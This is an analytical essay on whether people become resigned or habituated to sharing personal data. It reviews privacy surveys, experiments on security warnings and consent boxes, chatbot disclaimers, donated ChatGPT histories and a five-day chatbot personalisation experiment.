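The usual alternative explanation, which researchers call the privacy calculus, comes from economics and treats disclosure as an informed trade. It predicts that people will share less when they learn the terms are worse than they thought, as they did in the supermarket questions. It also predicts that people who think the exchange is fair will accept it more often, which they did.

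People who trade their data for a service are often not well informed about the trade. Turow and colleagues quote three economists, Alessandro Acquisti, Curtis Taylor and Liad Wagman, who acknowledge that many if not most consumers lack the awareness and technical skill to protect their information. Chatbot users seem to have the same problem. In *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of 224 people's views on using ChatGPT at work, 90% wrongly believed that their personal information would be anonymised, which the privacy policies listed only as a possibility. Someone who pastes in a client's complaint on that assumption has misunderstood the terms of the trade.

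The "privacy paradox" is the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how freely they give up data. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a review of research on the paradox that found the evidence for it weak. Some observers conclude from the paradox that people care less than they say, in which case their stated concern should barely predict their behaviour. In the 2026 ChatGPT study, more worried people did use it slightly less, but the correlation was only −0.14, so worry accounted for about 2% of the variation in how often people used it. That link is weak, but general worry about privacy is a poor guide to any single decision, since someone who cares a great deal about their medical history may still ask a chatbot to tidy up a spreadsheet.

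Resignation would resolve the paradox, because people who mind data collection but think resistance is useless will both complain and share their data. But this explanation fits almost any combination of survey answers.

### Still minding, or no longer noticing

Turow's surveys mostly found people who were resigned to data collection, not habituated to it. A resigned shopper hands over her loyalty card but still thinks, every week, that what she eats is none of the shop's business, while a habituated shopper has stopped thinking about it. In 2022, only 18% of respondents agreed that they didn't care what companies learned about them online.

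The 2023 report repeats Turow's prediction that a later generation will take giving up data for granted. If that shift had begun by 2022, fewer people should have called these exchanges unfair than in 2015. The share hardly changed for secret data collection and rose for shops building a picture of their customers. Strong disapproval fell on both questions, by 13 and 9 points respectively. People may be getting used to giving up data, or the drop may only reflect the survey's move from phone to web, since people often give more extreme answers to an interviewer.

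Surveys are also bad at detecting habituation. A shopper who feels nothing when he hands over his card at the till may well feel annoyed again, and say no, if a researcher asks whether the shop should be allowed to work out his income. Researchers would have to measure his reaction at the till to see that it had faded.

### Did anyone learn this?

Neither survey can show that people were taught to give up. The surveys sampled different people seven years apart, and neither compared people who had more contact with tracking to people who had less. A rise in resignation could come from news about data leaks or from a general loss of faith in institutions.

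Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Neglect to Resignation*, come closer because they followed individuals. They interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014 and went back to them in 2017, 2020 and 2023. Of the 31, 25 completed all four rounds. In 2014 one participant thought it reasonable for a phone to access photos and audio, since it couldn't work otherwise. By 2017 the same person wondered where the data behind the recommendations came from. In 2020 the participant was turning off important permissions, and in 2023 was doing "basically nothing", because "it cannot be solved at all".

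Twenty of the 25 participants went through three stages of accepting, resisting and giving up. Three others were still protecting themselves in 2023, one never took much interest, and one had given up before the study began. People in the resisting stage were usually alarmed by something they could see, such as an advert for fishing rods a minute after they had looked at fishing in another app, or a light showing that the microphone was on. In one case, someone used a participant's leaked ID number to take out a mortgage.

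This is decent evidence that resignation can be learned, but the order of events fits poorly with Turow's argument. People who get used to tracking should start out uneasy and end up calm. Most of these people started out calm, because they saw the permissions as part of how an app works. Using their phones for longer made them more uneasy, and they gave up only after that. They behaved much the same in 2023 as in 2014, but their opinion of it had got worse.

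The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts. Being asked about privacy every three years may also have made participants more alert to it than other people. The last interviews took place in 2023, when chatbots were still new to most people.

### What people think of AI companies

More recent polls cover AI directly. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*. The share who used chatbots had risen from 33% in 2024 to 49%, while the share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly had stayed at 59%. Most (71%) expected their personal information to become less secure as AI use grew, and 3% expected it to become more secure.

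Overall distrust of the companies stayed at 59%, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The two groups use chatbots at almost exactly the same rate, so politics probably had more to do with these changes than experience with chatbots did. This makes it harder to read the flat overall figure as a sign that people are resigned to using products from companies they distrust.

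Not everyone has given in. Among the half of adults who don't use chatbots, Gottfried and colleagues found that 54% gave concern about how their personal information would be used as a major reason, while 60% said they just weren't interested. These answers don't prove why people stay away. Many people can still refuse to use chatbots, but refusing may be harder at work, where 38% of employed adults now use them. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, says people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". An employee who uses a chatbot because her manager expects it is hardly trading her data for a benefit, and she hasn't necessarily got used to handing it over.

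Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that heavy users were about as likely as people who hadn't used AI in the past month to expect it to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security (69% against 68%). Heavy users were less likely to expect a *very* negative effect (39% against 51%). Using AI may have made them less worried about their data, or the most worried people may have avoided AI.

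Trust in the answers follows a very different pattern and is higher among people who use AI more. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a poll of 1,090 adults in November 2025, found that 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in the information it provides, compared with 20% of people who never used it. Only 5% of all adults had a lot of trust. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but the poll, like KFF's similar finding on health advice, doesn't show whether the use or the trust came first.

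Together, the two polls suggest that regular users trust what a chatbot tells them much more than other people do, but are about as worried as others about what happens to their data. So if everyday use teaches people anything, it may be more likely to teach them to defer to chatbots than to feel comfortable disclosing personal data.

Chatbot users show signs of resignation too. The 300 respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) tended to worry about the privacy of their ChatGPT conversations and to doubt that they would stay private. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 34% of participants doubted that a chatbot's privacy controls would work as promised. One said of a delete option, "I would still wonder if it's actually deleted". Forty people said such controls would let them be more honest, but also said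 they weren't sure the controls would protect them. To win these people over, a company would have to prove that deletion works.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center could test whether using AI changes how much people worry about privacy. It interviewed 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July 2026 and recorded how often they used AI each time, but it asked about privacy only in the summer. If it asks them about privacy again next year, it can check whether those who started using chatbots in the meantime became less worried than those who didn't.

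## Consent boxes and warnings: how repetition makes people stop reading

Surveys cannot pinpoint when a shopper stops feeling anything at the till. Researchers have come much closer with computer warnings, by recording people's brain activity, eye movements and clicks as the same box appears repeatedly. Their work is the most direct evidence of habituation in the strict sense, but it shows only that people pay less attention to a notice. Someone who no longer reads privacy warnings may dislike data collection as much as ever.

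### How attention to a warning fades

The first time a box warns a man that an app wants to use his microphone, he looks it over and forms a mental model of it. When a similar box appears, he automatically compares it with the model. If the two match, he relies on the model and looks less closely at the box, but his attention returns if something about the box is new. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning.

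Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the process in fifteen people over five consecutive days. The participants lay in a brain scanner at the same time of day while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed in with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half changed each time, for example by turning red or wobbling.

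People's eyes paused an average of 9.1 times per viewing on the first day and 7.4 times by the fifth. Within a day, the number of pauses fell by about 0.25 with each repetition. It rose by about 0.37 overnight, roughly half of what had been lost. By the fifth day, the scans showed no significant overnight recovery. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly.

People don't normally see 260 images a day while lying in a scanner, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. They built an app shop, and 102 students used it on their own Android phones for 15 weekdays. Each day the students picked three of ten little-known apps to install and rank. Before each download, a box listed the permissions the app required. The researchers told students to always refuse four permissions, including deleting their photos and selling their browsing data, and warned them that they could lose their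 course credit if they reviewed too many apps with these permissions. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the four before starting.

At first the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warning always looked the same refused 55%, although they had seen fewer than five boxes a day. Students whose warning kept changing in appearance refused 76%. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse a risky app, but this wasn't enough to stop the decline.

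In a survey at the end, the students rated their concern about the four risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, against 2 for the harmless ones. Many of them had therefore been approving permissions that they still said worried them. The ratings are weaker evidence because the instructions had told the students what to worry about. Still, their behaviour seems to have changed without the change in values that Turow's argument requires.

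Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, and some may have learned from this that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues reply that the changing warnings were equally empty, yet students kept obeying them more often. This explains the 21-point gap between the groups well, but not why obedience also fell by 11 points among students who saw the changing warnings. Those students may have got used to the warnings as well, or stopped believing them.

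### Trained by licence agreements

By 2010 most computer users had clicked through years of licence agreements, the long legal texts people must accept to install a program. In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) asked whether this had affected how people answer requests they are free to refuse. They showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in one of 12 versions, which differed in, for example, how polite the request was and whether the button text made the decision look voluntary.

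Polite wording made people less likely to consent, although research in social psychology had suggested the opposite. Buttons that indicated the choice was voluntary also reduced consent. The more the consent dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it.

Böhme and Köpsell concluded that people had become used to boxes that left them no choice, and now blindly accepted anything that looked like one. They recorded how long people took and whether they opened the online help, to separate considered answers from automatic ones. Sauro's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* quotes their report that more than half of users took less than eight seconds, too little time to read the notice. They thought politeness persuaded some people, but that automatic responses outweighed this effect. These users had gone out of their way to install a privacy tool, so one would expect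 them to read such a notice more carefully than most people.

The claim about training is an inference, which Böhme and Köpsell qualify with "presumably". The experiment varied the dialog, not how many licence agreements people had seen before. There is also a simpler explanation for part of the result. Some people may have refused because a button that made the choice look voluntary helped them understand that they could.

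Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested the carry-over more directly. They paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a box reported the person's score, and the person had to click "continue". At one point a security message appeared instead, either after the first picture or after the fifteenth. The messages imitated real ones from the Firefox browser, and two of them looked much like the score box. The published odds imply that people agreed to the messages about this often:

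| Message | Looks like the score box? | Agreed after 1 picture | Agreed after 15 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website wants the user's location | Very much | 25% | 46% |
| A website wants to install a browser extension | Fairly | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | Little | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet that contains macros | Little | 13% | 8% |

After dismissing 14 harmless score boxes, people were nearly twice as likely to give away their location when shown a warning they had not seen before in the task. The result for the browser extension was only just statistically significant. To check whether people were just tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead, and they dismissed it no faster after 15 pictures than after one. The messages differed in content as well as looks, so the resemblance may not be the only reason for the pattern.

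If habituation spreads like this, every pointless box makes people less likely to read the important ones. Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, describe attention as a scarce resource and say that anyone who adds an unnecessary prompt leaves less of it for everyone else who needs it. A chatbot company might ask a woman for permission to connect her medical records. If the request looks like the cookie banners she dismisses every day, she may accept it without reading it, even though she has never seen it before.

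### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Chatbot users see repeated warnings too. ChatGPT has carried a standing line that reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Warnings inside the answers, however, have become rarer. According to eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*, researchers gave 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen others. Only about 1% of the 2025 outputs included a warning that the system was not qualified to give medical advice. Telling the user to see a doctor did not count as a warning.

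Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses, then received feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, supporting the other diagnosis. Only half of the students saw the warning, which was displayed prominently with the feedback. It made no significant difference to how much they followed the advice. The researchers had made the cases ambiguous on purpose, so a student who switched was not necessarily wrong. The trial therefore doesn't show whether a warning helps people catch an actual mistake.

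*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a research review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), describes another experiment that comes closer to that question. Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic problems and numerical estimates, some of it wrong. They tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting the words the model was unsure of, and answers that people had to work out from the advice. Each reduced excessive reliance in at least some versions of the task. But people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad, and some became more confident after a poor decision.

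Spearing and colleagues, also in the review, similarly found that warning people about AI as a source made them more sceptical of it overall but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had generated.

A disclaimer could even increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) describes a participant who felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. That is one remark in a student's survey of 52 people, and the ratings do not support the idea. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.40 when it appeared in bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. People evidently cannot report this influence reliably, so researchers need to observe people's behavior.

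These experiments can't show whether chatbot warnings fail because people have got used to them, since they did not track how the response to a disclaimer changed with repeated use. The medical students may have seen ChatGPT's standing disclaimer hundreds of times before the trial. It could have worked at first and then lost its effect, or it may never have worked on anybody.

Nobody seems to have run a chatbot version of the three-week app experiment, which could show whether a disclaimer's effect lasts. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies and describe none as testing a disclaimer over weeks or months. Their review may have missed one, but for now there is no good evidence either way. A company could test this by showing new users either a fixed warning or one that keeps changing its appearance, planting an occasional harmless error, and counting how often each group checks the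 answers. If habituation is the problem, both groups should check about equally often at first, and then the group with the fixed warning should check less often than the other.

Specific help seems to work better than a general warning, at least in the short run. A person told only that mistakes are possible still has to guess which sentence contains one. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources, but that explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources help because they make checking easier. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, people caught more errors after reading descriptions of where the AI tended to fail.

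### Told many times, still not informed

These experiments concern deference. Cookie banners are a reasonable guide to how people respond to notices about their data, and habituation only partly explains that response. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied real cookie banners and found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time, even when the design did not push them to. Hiding some options behind extra clicks strongly shifted people's choices towards the options that were easier to reach. People can make these choices with full attention because they want to read the page.

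In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) showed 150 university students a cookie dialog and then asked them what they had agreed to. Some of the students saw a version with a highlighted button that selected everything. They agreed to more uses of their data than the others, were worse at recalling their choice, and regretted it more often when reminded of it. The dialog had set out the purposes and the students had clicked to confirm, so a company could have produced a record of their consent even though many of them did not know what they had consented to.

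This complicates the idea that a hidden curriculum teaches people something "without being told". Most people in the survey of ChatGPT use at work were wrong about anonymisation, although the privacy policies covered it. A company can repeat a fact publicly for years and still have customers who don't know it. According to Martin, a lesson is no longer hidden once it is openly acknowledged, but a sentence that people no longer notice hardly counts as open acknowledgement.

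People may also learn from years of consent boxes that clicking the quickest button gets them where they want to go and has no bad consequences. This lesson isn't written in any of the boxes, even those with a full explanation of cookies.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal similarly distinguished between publishing information and informing people. It held the airline responsible for misleading information its chatbot gave a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

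### Is it foolish to skip the notice?

Perhaps people skip notices because reading them is a waste of time. Sauro examined records of about 2,500 people installing consumer software and found that they spent a median of six seconds on the licence page. He estimated that at most 8% read the whole agreement. He also asked why anyone would read a contract they can't negotiate, when the only alternative is not to use a program they have often already paid for. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that some people deliberately ignore security warnings, and cite Cormac Herley's 2009 argument that rejecting security advice can be rational.

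This objection is mostly right about licence agreements. It also fits the findings of *Blind Consent?*, a psychological study of online agreements, which found evidence against the common view that people skip them because of limited mental capacity. The study suggests that more people would read and understand the terms if they were short and readable. People who read terms when doing so takes little effort have not lost the ability to pay attention.

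The objection is weaker where reading would change the outcome. The students in the app experiment could have refused a risky app and picked another, and they had just been taught which permissions to look for. The permissions also differed between apps, so the students could not know what they were approving without reading the list. People who skip notices for good reasons should start reading again when the notice matters, but many of these students did not.

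The standing line that a chatbot can make mistakes is different again, because it never changes and someone who has read it once gains nothing by rereading it. A nurse might go a year without noticing the line and still look up every dose the chatbot gives her. Another user might read it every morning and never check anything. Measuring whether people still look at the line would therefore reveal little about how much they defer to the chatbot.

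Warnings that appear only beside doubtful answers would give people a reason to keep reading them. But the warnings would have to be right fairly often, since users who check ten flagged answers and find nothing wrong have good reason to ignore the next warning.

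## ChatGPT histories donated by 300 users: does disclosure grow over time?

Experiments with consent boxes last minutes or weeks, whereas many ChatGPT users still have their full chat histories, which can go back four years. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed 138,000 conversations donated by 300 users. Over the months, a growing share of these users disclosed personal data, and they disclosed more kinds of it. Karnam and colleagues suggest that this may point to deepening trust, though people who merely used ChatGPT more often would have produced much the same rise.

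### How the researchers got the histories and labelled them

The donors came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and held at least 100 conversations. They used the right of access in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to get a copy of their history. They earned $5 for donating the conversations, plus a few dollars for a survey and other files. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. The average donor had been active for 714 days and held 461 conversations, or about 20 a month.

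The donors wrote these messages before they had heard of the study, so the researchers' interest can't have changed what they typed. This is an advantage over WildChat, an older public collection whose users got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing what they wrote. But someone who had told ChatGPT about an affair or a bankruptcy might well refuse to donate the record for $5, so the donors may be less concerned about privacy than most users or have less sensitive histories.

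The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label each turn (one user message and the reply to it), because 138,000 conversations were too many to read by hand. To label personal data, it used only the user's message and applied the GDPR's broad definition, which covers a name or a home town as well as an illness or a religion. To check the labels, two researchers labelled 262 turns themselves, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's labels for personal data were right 79% of the time.

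This is less reassuring than it sounds, because GPT-4o found personal data in 22% of all turns. If the true share in the checked sample was similar, a program that labeled every turn as free of personal data would have been right about 78% of the time. The two researchers agreed closely about personal data, so most of GPT-4o's errors are probably real mistakes rather than matters of opinion. The labels are therefore much better for spotting large differences than small ones.

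### What the donors disclosed

Personal data appeared in 35% of the conversations. The most common kinds were locations, details about family and friends, and health information.

Such percentages depend heavily on what counts as personal information. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of more than 1,000 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They found personal information in 34.5% of the messages, using twenty categories that included habits and moods. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) examined 100,342 conversations shared through public links and flagged only 8% of them. Their definition left out religion and political opinions, and people presumably choose less private conversations to share.

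GPT-4o also judged whether each donor was treating ChatGPT as an adviser, an assistant or a companion. More than 35% of the companion-like turns contained personal data, compared with 18–20% of the others. But 43% of companion-like conversations were roleplay and 24% were about mental health, so the topic may explain much of the difference. In roleplay, GPT-4o may also have mistaken details about invented characters for the donor's personal data.

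Users disclosed personal data in 26% of turns in which ChatGPT used human-like language, such as "I am glad", and in 20% of turns in which it didn't. A turn starts with the user's message, so the disclosure apparently came before the human-like reply and may have prompted it. For example, if someone writes that their mother has died, ChatGPT is likely to offer sympathy. To find out whether the sympathy leads to more disclosure, the researchers would have to look at the user's next message.

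In the early months, between 60% and 70% of donors disclosed something personal. The share began to climb after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and eventually passed 90%. Over the whole period, an index of how varied each person's disclosures were rose from about 1.2 to 1.8. This appears to be the Shannon index, which Karnam and colleagues also used for topics. It is low when one kind of disclosure dominates and high when disclosures are spread evenly over many kinds. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a score of 1.2 corresponds to disclosing about three kinds of data equally often, and 1.8 to about six.

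### Heavier use could produce the same rise

A donor counts as disclosing if personal data turns up at least once, so people who talk to ChatGPT more have more chances to be counted. If nobody's willingness to disclose ever changed, and every conversation had an independent 35% chance of containing personal data, the chance of at least one disclosure in *n* conversations would be 1 − 0.65ⁿ, or 58% after two conversations, 73% after three and 92% after six. Going from two or three conversations a month to six would be enough to produce the rise in the study.

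A programmer may almost never mention anything personal, while someone going through a divorce may do so every evening. To reflect this variation, the last column below gives half of the people a 60% chance of disclosing something personal in each conversation and the other half a 10% chance, which keeps the average at 35%.

| Conversations in a month | Disclosed at least once, if everyone has a 35% chance each time | Disclosed at least once, if half have a 60% chance and half 10% |
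|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 58% | 52% |
| 3 | 73% | 60% |
| 6 | 92% | 73% |
| 20 | over 99% | 94% |

The share still rises when people differ, but more slowly. In the last column, going from three conversations a month to 20 raises the share from 60% to 94% without anyone becoming more open. These chances are invented, so they show only that volume *could* explain the result.

Karnam and colleagues don't report how many conversations each donor held per month, so it's unclear whether the donors used ChatGPT more over time. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of 52 people's ChatGPT or Claude histories, found that the number of messages each person sent doubled every year. If the 300 donors' use grew similarly, that growth alone could account for most or all of the rise.

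Labelling errors build up in the same way. The average donor had about 115 turns a month. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one turn in 20, someone with half that many turns who disclosed nothing would still have a 95% chance of being counted as disclosing something. Volume also affects the index of variety, because someone who discloses only three things in a month cannot score above 1.1, even if all three are of different kinds.

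A more informative measure is whether the *share* of each person's messages containing personal data went up. Zaman and Garimella come close to testing this for their donors. They calculated how much of each donor's disclosure fell in the first half of that donor's messages. If people disclosed more per message over time, the first half should contain less than half of the disclosures. On average it contained 52.2%, so the rate was flat or falling slightly.

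I see that as a reason to doubt that disclosure rose much, but it doesn't prove that nobody got used to disclosing. Habituation tends to be fastest at the start, as it was with security warnings, so comparing two halves could miss a change that was over within ten conversations. Half of these donors had sent at least 14% of their messages before they first disclosed anything. They may have been cautious at first, or may have started with impersonal tasks such as translation.

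### A new model, new subjects and new people

Between 2023 and 2025, users not only used ChatGPT more heavily but also talked to it about different things. Conversations on GPT-4o were more often about health (up 33%) and mental health (up 19%) than those on the older GPT-3.5, and less often about programming (down 52%). Personal data appeared in 51% of health conversations, so a shift towards health would raise disclosure even if people were no more open about their health than before.

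The change of subjects probably had little effect on the overall disclosure rate, though. Health made up about a tenth of all conversations, so an increase of a third adds about three percentage points. Even if each extra health conversation replaced one with no personal data, the share of conversations with disclosure would rise by only about one and a half points. Job searches, which also involve a lot of personal data, fell by half. The change of subjects explains the growing variety of disclosures much better. Someone who used ChatGPT only for code in 2023 and for code, cooking and back pain in 2025 will have mentioned more kinds of personal data without becoming more relaxed about sharing any of them.

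The share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language rose from about 30% to about 60%, while the donors' use of such language stayed between 20% and 30%. If human-like replies caused the whole gap between 20% and 26%, this increase would add about two percentage points to the share of turns with personal data.

The effect of new features is harder to judge. GPT-4o made it easier to talk to ChatGPT aloud, and 35% of spoken turns were companion-like, compared with 14% of other turns. People may say more when they don't have to type, or they may choose to speak when they want company.

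ChatGPT also gained a memory feature that carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 people in the same collection of donated histories. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request, and 28% contained personal data. Memory could increase or reduce how much people disclose. A man whose diabetes is already saved doesn't need to mention it again, so his later messages may contain less personal data even though the company still has the information. But a reply that mentions his diabetes may prompt him to report his latest blood test.

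Finally, the group of active users changed between early 2023 and 2025. The average donor's 714 days cover less than two of the roughly three years in the record, so many donors must have started later. A software developer who joined in January 2023 to fix code may never disclose much, while a retired teacher who joined in 2025 to ask about her knees may disclose health details from the first day. The share of users who disclose would then rise when the teacher joins, even if neither person's behavior changes.

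Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found this pattern among about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. As a group, users wrote longer sentences and turned to more complex tasks, but individuals changed much less. Most of the group's change came from new users who behaved differently from the start. The study was short and did not measure disclosure, but it is a good reason to distrust trends measured without following the same people.

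### Suggestions at the end of the reply

When the woman with the ache in her side describes it to a chatbot, the reply might end by asking whether she takes any regular medication. This is steering, an attempt by the system to set the next step of a conversation with a question or suggestion. If she answers, Karnam and colleagues count the attempt as successful. Donors followed a suggestion in 18% of turns and did not follow one in 25%. ChatGPT made no suggestion in the remaining 57%.

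Users followed at least one suggestion in about 11% of conversations before GPT-4o and in almost 50% afterwards. This is another "at least once" measure, so longer conversations could inflate it. But if the chance per turn had stayed the same, conversations would have had to become about six times as long to produce that increase, so length alone is unlikely to explain it. The evidence for a rise in steering is therefore stronger than the evidence for a rise in disclosure.

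Donors may have accepted more suggestions because ChatGPT offered more, or because the newer model's suggestions were more useful, so the increase doesn't show that they learned to go along with them. Over the whole record, donors followed about 43% of the suggestions they received. If the same person accepted a growing share of equally useful suggestions, that would be much better evidence of learning.

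Following a suggestion is also different from deference, since someone who accepts an offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list hasn't trusted ChatGPT with much. Donors were less likely to follow a suggestion when they used ChatGPT as an adviser (25%) than in companion-like conversations (42%).

ChatGPT's suggestions may matter more for disclosure. About 60% of conversations in which donors followed a suggestion contained personal data, compared with about 40% of those in which they ignored every suggestion. Part of this gap comes from how the terms are defined, since answering a question about one's medication counts as both following a suggestion and disclosing personal data. Longer conversations also give donors more chances to do both.

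Something similar may explain why Mollaeefar and colleagues found that, in longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. They think this may show people losing sight of privacy as they go on. People may also begin with a general question and get to their own case later, or give details only when the chatbot asks for them. A user who answers four sensible questions about a rash is cooperating, and her answers don't show whether she has become less careful.

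### Telling habituation from need

More than half of the donors' conversations about job searches and email drafting contained personal data. Much of this disclosure was simply part of the task. Unlike a supermarket, which can sell nappies without knowing who is buying them, a chatbot needs to know something about an applicant's career to write a covering letter. A person who asks for more help of this kind will disclose more without becoming any less uneasy about it.

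Not all of this information was necessary, however. A man who wants a polite email to his landlord about a broken boiler may mention that his wife has just left him. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people routinely share more than a task requires, and describes a method for finding the least personal information that still gets an equally useful answer. Applied to the donated histories, such a method could separate the details each request needed from those it didn't. The amount of unneeded detail should grow with experience if people disclose more through habituation, but stay about the same if they do so out of need.

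The next step would be to compare each person with their own past, as Cheng and colleagues did. They studied requests for a judgement or decision, such as "Am I being unreasonable?", rather than disclosure, but their results show how much the apparent trend depends on the measure. The number of such requests per person more than doubled each year. Among each person's messages on personal and subjective matters, the odds that a message was such a request rose by 40% a year. The share of such requests among all of a person's messages showed no clear change.

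To measure disclosure, it would make sense to compare similar tasks and look only at the first message of each conversation, before ChatGPT can ask for anything. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time passing, because a donor's five-hundredth conversation usually takes place on a newer model than their twentieth. This is easier because donors gained experience at very different speeds. If experience matters, disclosure should grow faster in people who went from 20 conversations to 500 in six months than in people who took two years, even while both groups were using the same model.

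These comparisons would still be imperfect. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Small Talk* that the topic, depth and length of disclosure tend to vary together in natural conversations. They also found that a model's reply to the same kind of disclosure can depend on what the user revealed earlier, so two people who open up equally may not get the same encouragement to continue. Controlled experiments, such as the five-day study *Tailored to you* (2026), can avoid some of these problems by assigning each person a version of the chatbot.

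The donated histories have an advantage over a five-day experiment because they are long enough to include breaks. Over two years, some donors will have stopped using ChatGPT for a month or two. Donors who had been sharing more than their tasks required out of habit should share less of this extra detail when they return, then gradually go back to their old level. A break should make no difference for donors who disclosed only what their tasks required. Researchers would have to exclude donors whose details ChatGPT had saved in its memory, since they might share less on their return only because they had already given it the information.

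## A five-day experiment: what repeated conversations changed

Donated chat histories show what people told ChatGPT over several years, but the donors picked their own topics and the product kept changing. In *Tailored to you*, published in September 2026, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose the topics and randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot. By the fifth day, participants were telling it slightly more about themselves. They were also more willing to say that it is acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI. This second result is the closest available measurement of the kind of lesson Turow described, but the experiment had no comparison group that didn't use AI.

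### How the experiment worked

The participants came from Prolific, the same paid research site as the donors. They first filled in a long survey about their personality, politics, hobbies and recent life events. They then talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, for $20 an hour. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 999 finished the fifth, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

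Each person got one of three versions. The first kept nothing from one day to the next. The second had a summary of everything the person had said in earlier sessions. The third had a written profile of the person from the start, drawn from the survey. The researchers told both personalised versions to use this information without mentioning that they had it.

Suppose a man mentions on the third day that his sister keeps borrowing money. When he has to plan a difficult conversation on the fifth day, the version with memory can suggest talking to her about the loans. The version with the profile may have a description of him as an accountant who worries a lot, but it has no record of the sister. With the version that keeps nothing, he has to explain the loans again.

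### What rose over the week

People rated the chatbot and the conversation after each session. The table gives the average rise in the group without personalisation, except in the last row. The second column is four times the first because there are four steps between five sessions.

| | Rise per session | Rise from day one to day five |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| How competent it seemed | 0.14 | 0.6 |
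| How useful it seemed | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| Willingness to act on its advice | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| How deep or intimate the conversation felt | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| Disclosures counted, without memory | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| Disclosures counted, with memory | 0.25 | 1.0 |

These changes are modest. People showed how close they felt by choosing one of seven pictures of overlapping circles, and over the week the average choice moved by a little over half a picture. Willingness to act on the advice rose by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but nobody checked whether people acted on it.

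The researchers counted disclosures by having a Gemini model split each person's messages into separate statements and pick out those about the person. Sessions averaged 3.04 disclosures when the assistant had no memory and 3.34 when it did. Combining these averages with the rises in the table gives an increase from about 2.7 disclosures on the first day to 3.4 on the fifth without memory, and from about 2.8 to 3.8 with it.

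The count includes many statements that few people would call private. Saying that you prefer red wine to white, for example, counts as disclosing an opinion. The published figures imply that, in the group without personalisation, opinions made up more than half of all disclosures, personal experiences a little under 30%, and plain facts such as age or occupation less than 5%. People who write more usually make more of these statements, and the analysis did not adjust for how much they wrote. It also counted the man's account of his sister's loans every time he gave it, so the count for the version without memory may include more repeats, and the count for the version with memory more new details.

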